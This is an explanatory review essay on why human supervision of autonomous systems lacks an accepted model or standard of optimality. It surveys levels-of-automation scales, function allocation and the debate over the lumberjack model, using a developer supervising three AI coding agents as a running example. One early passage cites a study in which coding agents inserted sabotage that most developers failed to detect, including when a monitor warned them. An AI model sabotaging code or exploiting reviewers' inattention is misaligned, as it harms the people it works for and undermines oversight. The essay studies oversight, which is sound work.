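# Why there is no agreed model or standard of optimality for human supervision of autonomous systems

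## What it means to supervise an autonomous system, and what an accepted model would provide

Human supervision of autonomous systems is the work that remains for people once a machine does a task largely by itself. A person sets the task, watches the machine, and corrects it or takes over when something goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, operators with power plants and drones, drivers with cars that steer themselves, and software developers with AI programs that write code. Researchers have studied this kind of supervision since at least the 1970s and have described parts of it in detail, but they have not agreed on a model of how person and machine work together or on a rule for how much supervision is best.

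A developer supervising three AI coding agents will serve as a running example. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a change to a piece of software, edits the files, runs the tests and repairs what fails. One agent is adding a feature to a website's front end, another is looking for a bug in the back end, and the third is writing tests. The back-end agent stops to ask a question while the other two keep working and adding to their logs. The developer has to decide which agent to check, when, and how thoroughly. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this set-up and reports interviews with 14 experienced developers in the researchers' own organisation, 8 of whom usually ran three sessions at once. Interviewees also said they had missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and had lost track of which session was working on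 what.

### The system, the supervisor and the amount of supervision

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a stretch of time without step-by-step human commands. Zilberstein's *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015) adds that people in AI generally count a system as autonomous if it can make and execute a plan for its goals even when it meets unexpected events. A thermostat fails that test, while a coding agent can pass it. Zilberstein calls a system "semi-autonomous" if it can run alone under some conditions but may need a person to finish the job, and he thinks many systems described as autonomous belong in this category. He gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot climb the stairs. The developer's back-end agent, stuck on its question, is also semi-autonomous.

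The supervisor is the person who sets the system's task, watches it, and can correct it or take over. The classic account is *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which came from a National Research Council workshop. It describes people who set a computer's starting conditions, monitor it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer handles moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and motors. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

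That account was developed for autopilots and industrial robots, and only its outline applies to coding agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and asked each to draw a diagram of their supervision. They identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (writing down recurring guidance so that the agents can reuse it). Waiting and reviewing are separate stages here, unlike in the earlier account.

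The amount of supervision is a combination of how often a person checks the system, how closely they check it, and how much power they have to intervene. The developer could look in every five minutes or only when an agent finishes. She could read each changed line or skim a summary. She could require her approval for every command or only keep the right to reject the result. These choices can vary separately, so supervision can increase in one respect without increasing in the others.

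A supervisor cannot simply monitor everything more closely, either. Long and colleagues cite figures of 34 to 47 tokens per second for an agent's output, against about 5.3 for an adult reader (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Three agents writing without pause would produce text about twenty times faster than she could read it. She may also miss problems in what she does read. In another study that Long and colleagues cite, of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them about it.

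### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field often describe a supervisor's position relative to "the loop", the system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A developer is in the loop if the back-end agent proposes to delete a database table and does nothing until she approves. She is on the loop if the front-end agent edits files freely while she watches and can stop it. She is out of the loop if the third agent writes and merges its tests while she sleeps.

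The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are less settled than they sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that in weapons policy they depend on who selects the target. A "fire and forget" missile that pursues a target chosen by an operator is an in-the-loop weapon, though nobody steers it after launch. With an on-the-loop weapon, the operator can monitor and halt the engagement. An out-of-the-loop weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

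Driving researchers define these terms differently. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) place a driver in the loop only if she both physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation. She is on the loop if she monitors while the car drives, and out of the loop if she does not monitor, even with both hands on the wheel. An operator who launches a missile and turns away would therefore be in the loop under the Pentagon's definition but out of it under this one. Merat and her colleagues, all human-factors specialists, report that they began with fundamental differences over what "the loop" was. They settled on a continuum of engagement rather than three separate states.

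Users of AI agents inherit several meanings of supervision at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces them to three fields: aviation, where a person must prevent harm; weapons, where a person must authorise consequential acts; and machine learning, where a person's feedback trains the system. A developer who clicks "approve" does all three jobs, and after enough clicks she stops reading what she approves, a problem known as "approval fatigue".

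Current guidance recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring and batch review. The human-oversight principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching them to the risk and reversibility of each action, and says developers may relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. This advice is sensible, but it leaves developers to work out how much to relax approvals for a given record of reliability.

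### What a model, a measure and a criterion each supply

To answer her question fully she would need three different things, and having one does not bring the others along.

A measure is a procedure that turns something about the interaction into a number. Long and colleagues took several measures as 16 developers did matched coding tasks with and without a supervision tool that combined a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard. With the tool, developers finished tickets (small units of assigned work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. They also reported that keeping track took less effort. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of success in redirecting the agents changed significantly.

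So people kept up with more work without feeling better able to steer it. The results cover only two arrangements in short tasks, so the developer cannot use them to predict what would happen with eight agents or over a month-long project. If the tool had raised output and lowered control, she could not have determined from the results which arrangement to prefer.

A model is a description of person, system and task precise enough to predict how a given arrangement will perform. Suppose she had one, and suppose it predicted (these figures are invented) that checking every agent every five minutes yields 6 finished tickets a day and lets 1 defect through, while checking every twenty minutes yields 10 tickets and lets 3 defects through. She now knows what each choice brings and still does not know which is better. If a missed defect costs as much as *c* tickets, the two days are worth 6 − *c*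 and 10 − 3*c*. Frequent checking wins when

6 − *c* > 10 − 3*c*, that is, when *c* > 2.

For a throwaway game prototype, *c* might be 0.5, and for payment software it might be 20. The ranking reverses between the two, even though the predictions are the same.

The value of *c* and the decision to count only tickets and defects are part of an optimality criterion, a rule for determining which of several possible arrangements is best. A criterion by itself is just as incomplete. She could choose to maximise tickets minus three for every missed defect, but without a model she would have to try each arrangement to find the best one. Without a measure she could not score even the ones she had tried, because missed defects are hard to count.

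*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a fair start on a criterion, but the paper lists how to evaluate effectiveness among the open challenges.

A model of supervision must cover the people as well as the machine. Zilberstein defines a strong semi-autonomous system as one that takes possible human help into account when it plans and always maintains a safe state. Whether a system meets this definition depends on assumptions about how late people may answer and which mistakes they may make. If the back-end agent can wait safely for one hour and the developer takes three to answer, the safety guarantee fails even though the software behaved as designed.

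An *accepted* model would be useful to more than a single developer. Sheridan and Hennessy saw explicit models as a common reference that researchers could use to test the same predictions in the laboratory, in simulators and in real plants, and as a way to give designers numbers in a form they already use. With such a model, evidence about pilots could be relevant to programmers. Regulators also have an interest, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube and colleagues note that compliance is hard to turn into testable criteria.

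### How people in the field state the gap

In 2003 AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on human interaction with autonomous systems. The organisers, led by David Kortenkamp and Mike Freed of NASA research centres, asked how to make people "more effective and safe" when they work with such systems. Their preface to AAAI's *Human Interaction with Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* lists the key problems. Among them:

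- when and how the system should notify people of events and take instructions from them;
- the mismatch between the software's representation of a task and the person's own picture of it, which can lead to unpredictable actions and human error;
- the naive understanding that people develop once they no longer do the routine work, and their wrong responses to anomalies as a result;
- interruptions that ignore the person's priorities;
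- when a person should change the system's level of autonomy, and with what support;
- models and software for groups of several people and several agents.

Most of this also describes the developer's troubles with her three agents. The organisers distinguished the roles a person can have: supervisor, bystander, collaborator, or user of an assistive agent. They listed models among the things still to be worked out, a milder version of the claim that no accepted model existed.

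Zilberstein later reported more bluntly that there was no universally accepted definition of semi-autonomous systems, no general-purpose algorithms for planning with a person involved, and no complete operational models of human cognition to build them on. Two years later, Andrew Ilachinski reviewed military autonomy for CNA, a US research organisation. His *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017) lists the lack of a universally agreed conceptual framework as one of four key gaps facing the Defense Department. He thought existing scales that rank systems by their autonomy were of limited use because they leave out context.

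Researchers still make this complaint. Gaube and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers, write in 2026 that notions of human oversight "lack a common foundational understanding". Similarly, Liu and Xu (2025) find in *Human-controllable AI* that people broadly endorse "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, but disagree about what it requires in practice.

These statements concern different gaps (a definition, a conceptual framework, an understanding of oversight), and none reports a systematic search that failed to find a predictive model. Several come from people who go on to propose the missing item themselves, which gives them a reason to conclude that it is missing. Still, a planning researcher, a defence analyst and a group that included psychologists and lawyers had little reason to coordinate, and they all describe a field without shared terms.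 Researchers can hardly agree on a model of supervision while they disagree about what supervision is.

### "Not found yet" or "not possible"

"There is no universally accepted model" can mean either that nobody has found one yet or that there is none to find. Sheridan's writings contain both views. A 1983 workshop of nine experts, which he chaired, concluded that "No single or simple model of supervisory control is appropriate at this time". The phrase "at this time" allows for a later one, and the workshop's report expected demand for more sophisticated models. In *Automation*, an undated essay, Sheridan compares modelling a person's relation to automation with modelling "management" and writes that expecting a single model at that level of generality does not seem to make sense. He expects human-factors specialists to work increasingly on models of the components of supervision, such as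 monitoring the automation and diagnosing its problems.

Mitchell and her co-authors make an argument about testing that also lends support to the pessimistic reading. People build AI agents to be flexible across uses, so nobody can list beforehand every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. A model that had to list those cases would never be finished, but many good models don't need to. A traffic engineer can predict a jam from flow rates without knowing where each driver is going, and a model of supervision might likewise use error rates and response times. It would be useful only if those measures stayed stable for long enough. Zilberstein gives reasons to doubt this on the human side, since people learn, get tired, and need time to switch between tasks.

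A universal criterion for supervision could still require different amounts of it in different circumstances. The strongest-sounding denial of such a criterion, a 2018 US government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, holds that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for weapons, because the appropriate level differs by system, by kind of warfare and even by function within one weapon. This rules out only a universal amount of supervision. For example, the single rule "check whenever the expected loss from not checking exceeds the burden of the check" would send the developer to the payment code every few minutes and to the game prototype once a day. People might still disagree about what counts as a loss, even if the prediction problem were solved.

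It may therefore be that a model is merely missing while a criterion everyone accepts is impossible, or the reverse. Whether a model is missing or impossible also affects what we should expect from research. If it is missing, partial models should gradually join up, and one fitted to pilots should need only new parameter values to work for programmers. If it is impossible, each partial model should keep failing when researchers apply it to a new kind of system, however well it worked on the original one.

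## Levels of automation as a shared description

A level of automation is a rank on a scale from full manual control to a machine that decides everything. Engineers first used such scales for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and others have since drawn them up for aircraft, cars, medical software and AI agents. These scales are only a partial model of supervision, but they are the nearest thing the field has to a common one, provided that the people who use them mean the same thing by a rank.

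### From a list of strengths to ten levels

The scales descend from an unranked list. Before the United States built a national air-traffic control system, a group of psychologists considered which of its jobs should go to people and which to machines, a decision that human-factors specialists call function allocation. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), contains eleven short statements now known as the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts. Six describe what people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. The other five describe what machines did better: responding fast and with precise force, repeating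 routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

Henneman and colleagues were more careful than a literal reading of the list, which implies that each job should go to whichever does it better, person or machine. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build, and they advised great caution in assuming that a person can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. They also sketched four arrangements for air-traffic control that were in effect levels of automation, though they didn't use the term. These ran from fully automatic control, through automatic control with a person monitoring, to control by people using data supplied by machines.

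*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Sheridan's group at MIT was then developing an arm that an operator could either steer by hand or teach to do a task, such as unscrewing a nut, and then leave to do it alone. A person and a computer could divide such work in many ways, and the report's scale of levels of automation puts ten of them in order. Most people now know the scale in a wording from 2000, which Cummings (2014) reproduces in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*

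Suppose the developer's back-end agent has found the cause of its bug, and there are several ways to fix it.

- At level 1 she gets no help. She thinks of the fixes, picks one and types it in.
- At level 2 the agent lists all the possible fixes, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. She still makes the change.
- At level 5 the agent makes the change if she approves.
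- At level 6 it announces the change and goes ahead after, say, ten minutes unless she vetoes it.
- At level 7 it makes the change and then always tells her. At level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to.
- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores her.

The largest step is from level 5 to level 6, because the supervisor's silence now allows the action instead of blocking it. If she is at lunch, the level-5 agent does nothing and the level-6 agent edits the code. The step from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list of options. The levels are ordered, but the distances between them are unequal, and different steps change different things: who comes up with the options, who has the authority to act, and what the person hears afterwards.

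A level also describes only part of the amount of supervision. It specifies how much power she has to intervene, but not how often or how closely she checks. She is at level 5 whether she reads each proposed fix for ten minutes or clicks "approve" after two seconds.

### Four stages instead of one

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the levels separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. An agent might collect error logs from every server unprompted (level 9 for acquiring), group them by likely cause (level 7 for analysing), offer a few fixes (level 3 for deciding) and install the one the developer approves (level 5 for acting). Another agent might work only from bug reports that the developer pastes in, and then write and install fixes without asking. Its levels for the four stages could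 be 2, 3, 9 and 9.

When two systems are each ranked from 1 to 10 at four stages, one is clearly more automated than the other only if it ranks at least as high at every stage. At a single stage, the first system ranks at least as high as the second in 55 of the 100 possible pairs of ranks. If the ranks are random, the chance that this holds at all four stages is 0.55⁴, or about 0.09. The same is true in the other direction, so only about 18% of random pairs have a clear order. Designers do not choose at random, so the share among real systems will differ, but the profiles still do not form a single scale from manual to automatic. Averaging the four ranks would not restore one, because the steps between ranks have no fixed size.

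Dividing the task was still useful because it let people give advice about one stage at a time, as a National Academies panel had done for air-traffic control in 1998. The panel recommended high levels of automation for gathering and presenting information and for decisions that involve little uncertainty and risk, but treated more uncertain and riskier decisions separately. The ten ranks fitted the stages less well. When European air-traffic researchers later compared 26 real automated functions with the theory, they ended up with five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for deciding and eight for acting.

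### Levels for cars and for AI agents

Drivers have encountered levels of automation through the scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). The US road-safety regulator adopted the scale. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver does everything else, including supervising the car and taking over the instant it is necessary.

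These numbers record what the manufacturer intended. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, point to a clause in the standard by which levels are "assigned, rather than measured". One car can also offer several features at different levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, add that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, so a car that can brake by itself to avoid a pedestrian may still count as Level 0.

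The most widely borrowed scale for AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five levels with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and searches the web while the agent summarises pages on demand. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who splits the plan with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her views, and she can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. At level 4 she is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password or a signature on something consequential. At level 5 she is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

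Because the agent has the same model and tools throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do. For example, a very capable agent can ask for approval before every step, while an agent that can only use a calculator can run all day unsupervised.

Their proposed test for assigning a level fits this idea badly. An examiner first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold T. Otherwise, the examiner adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent reaches T. Lowering T can therefore raise an agent's level without any change to its design. A capable agent with a pause button and a comment box could also reach T without help and be rated level 5, even though a level-5 agent by definition gives its user no means of involvement except the off-switch.

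By 2026 designers of agent scales were again splitting the single rank, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps five levels adapted from Feng and colleagues for who approves what, and adds five more for how far the agent's actions reach. These need separate scales because, in the developer's case, whether she can restore a deleted database table depends on the backups and not on her approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a five-level scale for what an organisation allows an agent to do, with informal labels from "hands on" to "mind off", and predicts that most real applications will stay on the lowest three levels. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions with three sub-dimensions each, for a total of 21 ratings.

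Some professions also have their own scales. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels for medical agents, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes five for software work and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. There is no agreement on what is being ranked. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition of an agent, and they count autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent.

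### One agent on three scales

The differences would matter little if the scales classified particular systems the same way. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes AI agents that send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, and places them at level 2 on the scale from 0 to 5 in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). They carry out sub-tasks unaided but cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond them and hand it back to a person, as level 3 requires.

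The same agents would rank much higher on the other scales. The table's rating on Mirsky's scale is the published one, and its ratings on the other two come from applying their wording to an agent that contacts its owner only when it gets stuck.

| Scale | Property ranked | Rank of the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | who decides, and what the person hears | 7 if it always reports its actions, 8 if it reports only on request |
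| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | the role left to the user | 4, approver |
| Mirsky (0 to 5) | what the agent can handle, and whether it knows its limits | 2 |

No formula converts one column of ranks into another, because the scales order different properties. An agent can have a great deal of freedom and a poor grasp of its own limits. A supervisor would most want to know about that combination, but she would see it only by reading two scales side by side. "Level 2" alone could mean a car that she has to watch constantly or an agent at Feng and colleagues' collaborator level.

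Even plain words have changed meaning. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorts developers' wishes about AI by autonomy level, with categories such as suggestion, approval, veto and monitoring only. It uses "veto" to mean that the AI acts and the person can override it afterwards, whereas on Sheridan and Verplank's scale a veto comes before the machine acts. If the AI is emailing a customer, only a veto before it acts can stop the customer from getting the email.

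### Objections from people who tried to use the levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The Board's task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and judged them unhelpful for design. Its main argument was that a system can be at more than one level at once. For example, a drone may hold its course by itself while a person points the camera, and this division of work may change when the drone lands.

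Ranking the four stages of a task separately solves only part of this problem. The Board lists four things that the operator of an unmanned vehicle controls (movement, sensors, communications and status monitoring) and three phases of a mission (start, main part and end). Rating all four stages for each of these things in each phase would take 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 ranks for the operator alone, not counting the team leader or the mission commander. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that adding more hierarchies would leave designers with a description of each unique arrangement, without the general predictions that made levels attractive.

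The Board also objected that the services had turned the scales into roadmaps, on which a programme advances by reaching the next level. The task force thought that this focused attention on the machine instead of the joint work of machine and operator, and produced brittle designs that needed extra staff when something unexpected happened. It based this view on that review of studies and on what its members saw in the services, not on a controlled comparison of systems built with and without levels. The Board proposed that designers instead examine each system from three perspectives: the users at different ranks of command, the phases of the mission, and the trade-offs between kinds of performance. This is a better checklist, but it also doesn't rank designs or forecast their performance.

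Some airlines reached a similar conclusion by experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report on flight-deck systems, written by a working group of regulators and industry, which describes several airlines whose policies first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy. After training pilots and flying under these policies, some of them decided that no hierarchy existed, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. For example, one pilot may fly by hand with automatic throttle while another uses the autopilot but sets the thrust herself, so each has automated something the other has not. These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suits the situation.

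At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said that a technical section on drilling automation had discussed levels of automation at five or six meetings. It had considered Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and the rival taxonomy in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). He asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that the concept was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is one exchange, reported by a critic of the scales who was there, but the engineers had good reason to want a workable scheme.

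### Whether a machine simply takes a person's place

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods made the deeper objection that automation changes what people do and creates new strengths and weaknesses in them, often ones the designer did not foresee. In their view, the Fitts list and the levels both encourage the mistaken idea that a job has fixed parts, and that a designer can move one from the person to the machine without changing the rest.

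The developer's bug is an example of this. At level 4, she judges a suggested fix and makes the change herself. At level 6, she has to notice an announcement within ten minutes and judge a change she has not worked on. The agent now does the typing, but she has a new task that her practice at level 4 does little to prepare her for.

Canellas and Haga apply the argument to Level 2 cars. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team in which only the partner has the instructions. The partner may stop at any moment without notice, and the other member must then finish the work at once and is at fault if the team fails. They argue that the Level 2 driver is in this position because she does whatever the car cannot, including long, uneventful monitoring. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people do this badly. All five fatal Tesla crashes that they count involved Level 2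 systems. Without a figure for the miles driven, this count cannot show that Level 2 is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but the argument about the driver's task does not depend on it and is the stronger part of their case.

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make machines into good team players instead of asking who does what. Engineers can fairly reply that somebody must decide what the software will do before anyone can write it. Sheridan has added that nobody has yet defined cooperation between person and machine in terms a designer could use. Jamieson and Skraaning would gladly abandon the levels of automation, but they also warn against replacing them with a single idea such as teamwork or trust.

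### The case for keeping them

Defenders of the Fitts list say that critics should judge it as a scientific theory, which has to explain which jobs people have automated but need not tell an engineer what to automate next. By that standard it does well, because it is short and easy to understand, and it fits aviation, robotics and driving, where machines took over strenuous and routine work while people kept diagnosis and planning. More detailed theories are more precise but cover less. One uses a driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long to delay messages to the driver, and it applies to little else.

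The defence works best for the rule behind the list, that people automate a job once a machine does it better. The entries have become dated. The 1951 list put inductive reasoning on the human side, but the developer's agent now guesses at the cause of a bug and tests the guess. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that making a list had been a trap. Without the entries, the rule requires a new comparison of person and machine for every task. It also doesn't tell a supervisor who has already given the job to the machine how closely to watch it.

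Another defence of the levels is that they were only ever a vocabulary. Canellas and Haga quote Sheridan, who said in 2018 that he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation". The Defense Science Board agreed that the scale began as a way to describe the state of an interaction at a given moment, and blamed those who had turned it into a series of milestones. Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the human operator early, found that the levels helped them picture possible designs and argue about them.

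Treating the scales as a shared description answers the charge that they make poor design rules, but people keep using them as rules. The National Academies panel recommended high levels for some tasks, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, calls for stricter controls as the level rises. The vocabulary is also less common than this defence requires, because "level 2" and "veto" mean different things in different scales. The scales do all describe who decides and who can stop the machine. That is useful, but a developer would convey it better by saying "it acts unless I object within ten minutes" than by saying "level 6". Neither phrase shows how many bad fixes she will miss in those ten minutes. The levels could show that only if they tracked how people perform, which would have to be tested by experiment.

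## Whether the level of automation predicts how people perform

The best-known prediction about levels of automation is the lumberjack model, named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. According to the model, as a machine takes over more of a job, routine performance improves and the person's mental workload (the share of her limited attention and effort that the task takes up) decreases. But her situation awareness, which is her grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, gets worse. If the machine then fails, she recovers less well than she would have with less automation, because she has lost track of the situation.

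Suppose the developer's back-end agent has been finding bugs and installing fixes by itself for a month. She has probably closed more bug reports, with less effort, than if it had only grouped the error logs for her. When the agent breaks down, she has to find a bug in code she hasn't read for weeks.

If the model is right, a supervisor who knows only how automated a system is can predict whether each of four outcomes will rise or fall, which none of the scales alone would allow.

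### What 18 experiments found

To compare how automated systems are, the model's proponents combined the levels of automation with the four stages of a task into a single rank, the degree of automation. One system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level at the same stage, acts at a later stage, or automates more stages. For example, an agent that suggests a fix has a higher degree than one that only analyses the logs.

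As with the separate ranks for each stage, some pairs of systems still cannot be ordered. For example, nobody can say whether an agent that analyses the logs entirely by itself has a higher degree of automation than one that leaves most of the analysis to the developer but lists possible fixes.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and air-traffic control. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome. They gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

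They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, for each experiment. It is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose people perform equally well with the two lower of three degrees and significantly better with the highest. Three pairs of conditions differ in degree, but only two of these also differ in performance, and in both the higher degree did better. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by a term that allows for ties:

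(2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

Finally, the team averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Prediction | Experiments | Average tau | Taus in the four experiments without students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | better | 16 | +0.51 | +1, 0, 0, −0.82 |
| Mental workload | lower | 12 | −0.24 | 0 |
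| Situation awareness | worse | 11 | −0.29 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Recovery after a failure | worse | 9 | −0.34 | 0 |

The evidence for better routine performance is strong (p < 0.001), and the evidence for worse recovery is reasonable (p = 0.03). The result for awareness only just reached the usual 5% threshold. The weakest support is for what seems the most obvious part of the model, that more automation means less work. The workload test statistic was −1.28, short of the −1.36 needed to meet even the looser threshold that the team had set, and workload rose steeply in two of the 12 experiments.

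The trade-off was more consistent, with tau higher for routine performance than for recovery in eight of the nine experiments that measured both. The team found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without the drawbacks, which counts against the older advice that medium levels are best.

They also looked at six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. They suggested that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves, and advised designers to leave people some part in the decision if recovery matters. For the developer, the risky step would then be moving from an agent that groups the error logs to one that picks the fix. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and Onnasch and Manzey, another member of the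 2014 team, had helped run both.

Ranks also omit the size of an effect. An experiment with two conditions can only have a tau of +1, 0 or −1, so a significant gain of half a second counts as much as one of half an hour. An experiment with too few participants to detect a real difference scores 0, the same as one where no difference exists. The developer therefore cannot use tau to judge whether an extra bug fixed each day is worth a slower recovery once a year. The 2014 team acknowledged that their method discarded this information, but later writers often treat the matter as settled. For example, Johnson (2025), a paper on human-centred industry, cites the analysis as evidence of "clear trade-offs".

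### Students and professionals

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, examined the other four separately and found little of the predicted pattern, as the last column of the table shows. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved in the experiment with airline pilots but got worse in one with military personnel who were not experts in the task. Air-traffic controllers showed no effect on any outcome.

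These results are less damaging than they seem, because most of the cells are empty. Only the experiment with controllers measured recovery after a failure, so the four experiments provide very little evidence about the model's most worrying claim. Mica Endsley, who developed one of the main tests of situation awareness, also pointed out that some of the experiments were small. The military experiment had six participants, and another had three for each level of automation. A non-significant result from so few people is weak evidence for or against an effect.

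*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which models an entire nuclear power plant. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one at each of four degrees of automation. A computerised procedure system helped them to test the plant's pressure relief system. The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves.

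In every scenario, one relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve, the block valve, to compensate. Later, a new disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve a problem again. If the crew was slow to close the block valve, the plant lost coolant.

The crews handled the valve about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation (p = 0.01), the opposite of the prediction. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in the awareness scores.

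### The argument over the simulator study

The model's defenders disputed nearly all of this. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. It had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a statistical power of 0.94), and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This answers the objection for effects of that size, but smaller ones could still matter in a nuclear plant.

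The awareness result is harder to defend. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight measurements of the plant's state had been, and the researchers scored these ratings by whether they agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues thought the questionnaire partly tested general knowledge of the plant, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

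Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has properly validated any awareness measure for process control, and that the 2014 team had also used a liberal measure by counting operators' errors as evidence of lost awareness. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the questionnaire tested whether the operators were following events. The evidence that awareness rose is therefore weaker than the evidence that recovery did not get worse.

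The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack model. At higher degrees of automation, they reported more difficulty staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the automation. Wickens and colleagues thought the study gave these ratings too little weight. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies air-traffic control and submarine tasks, agreed, arguing that experts manage their own workload and can tell when an unexpected event might overwhelm them. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators might have been unused to the new system or might have disliked it, and that nobody would need experiments if such ratings were always right.

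Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could test only the half of the trade-off that concerns failures.

Loft's main suggestion was to use Bayes factors to reanalyse the existing experiments with professionals. When an ordinary significance test finds no effect, it does not show how strongly the data support there being none. A Bayes factor measures this by comparing how well the data fit the two hypotheses. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" would mean that the data are ten times as likely if automation makes no difference to recovery as they are if it does.

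Jamieson and Skraaning saw the appeal but worried that the answer would depend on subjective assumptions made in advance. That is a difficulty here because the two sides start from very different expectations. But they could report the factor under both sets of assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes.

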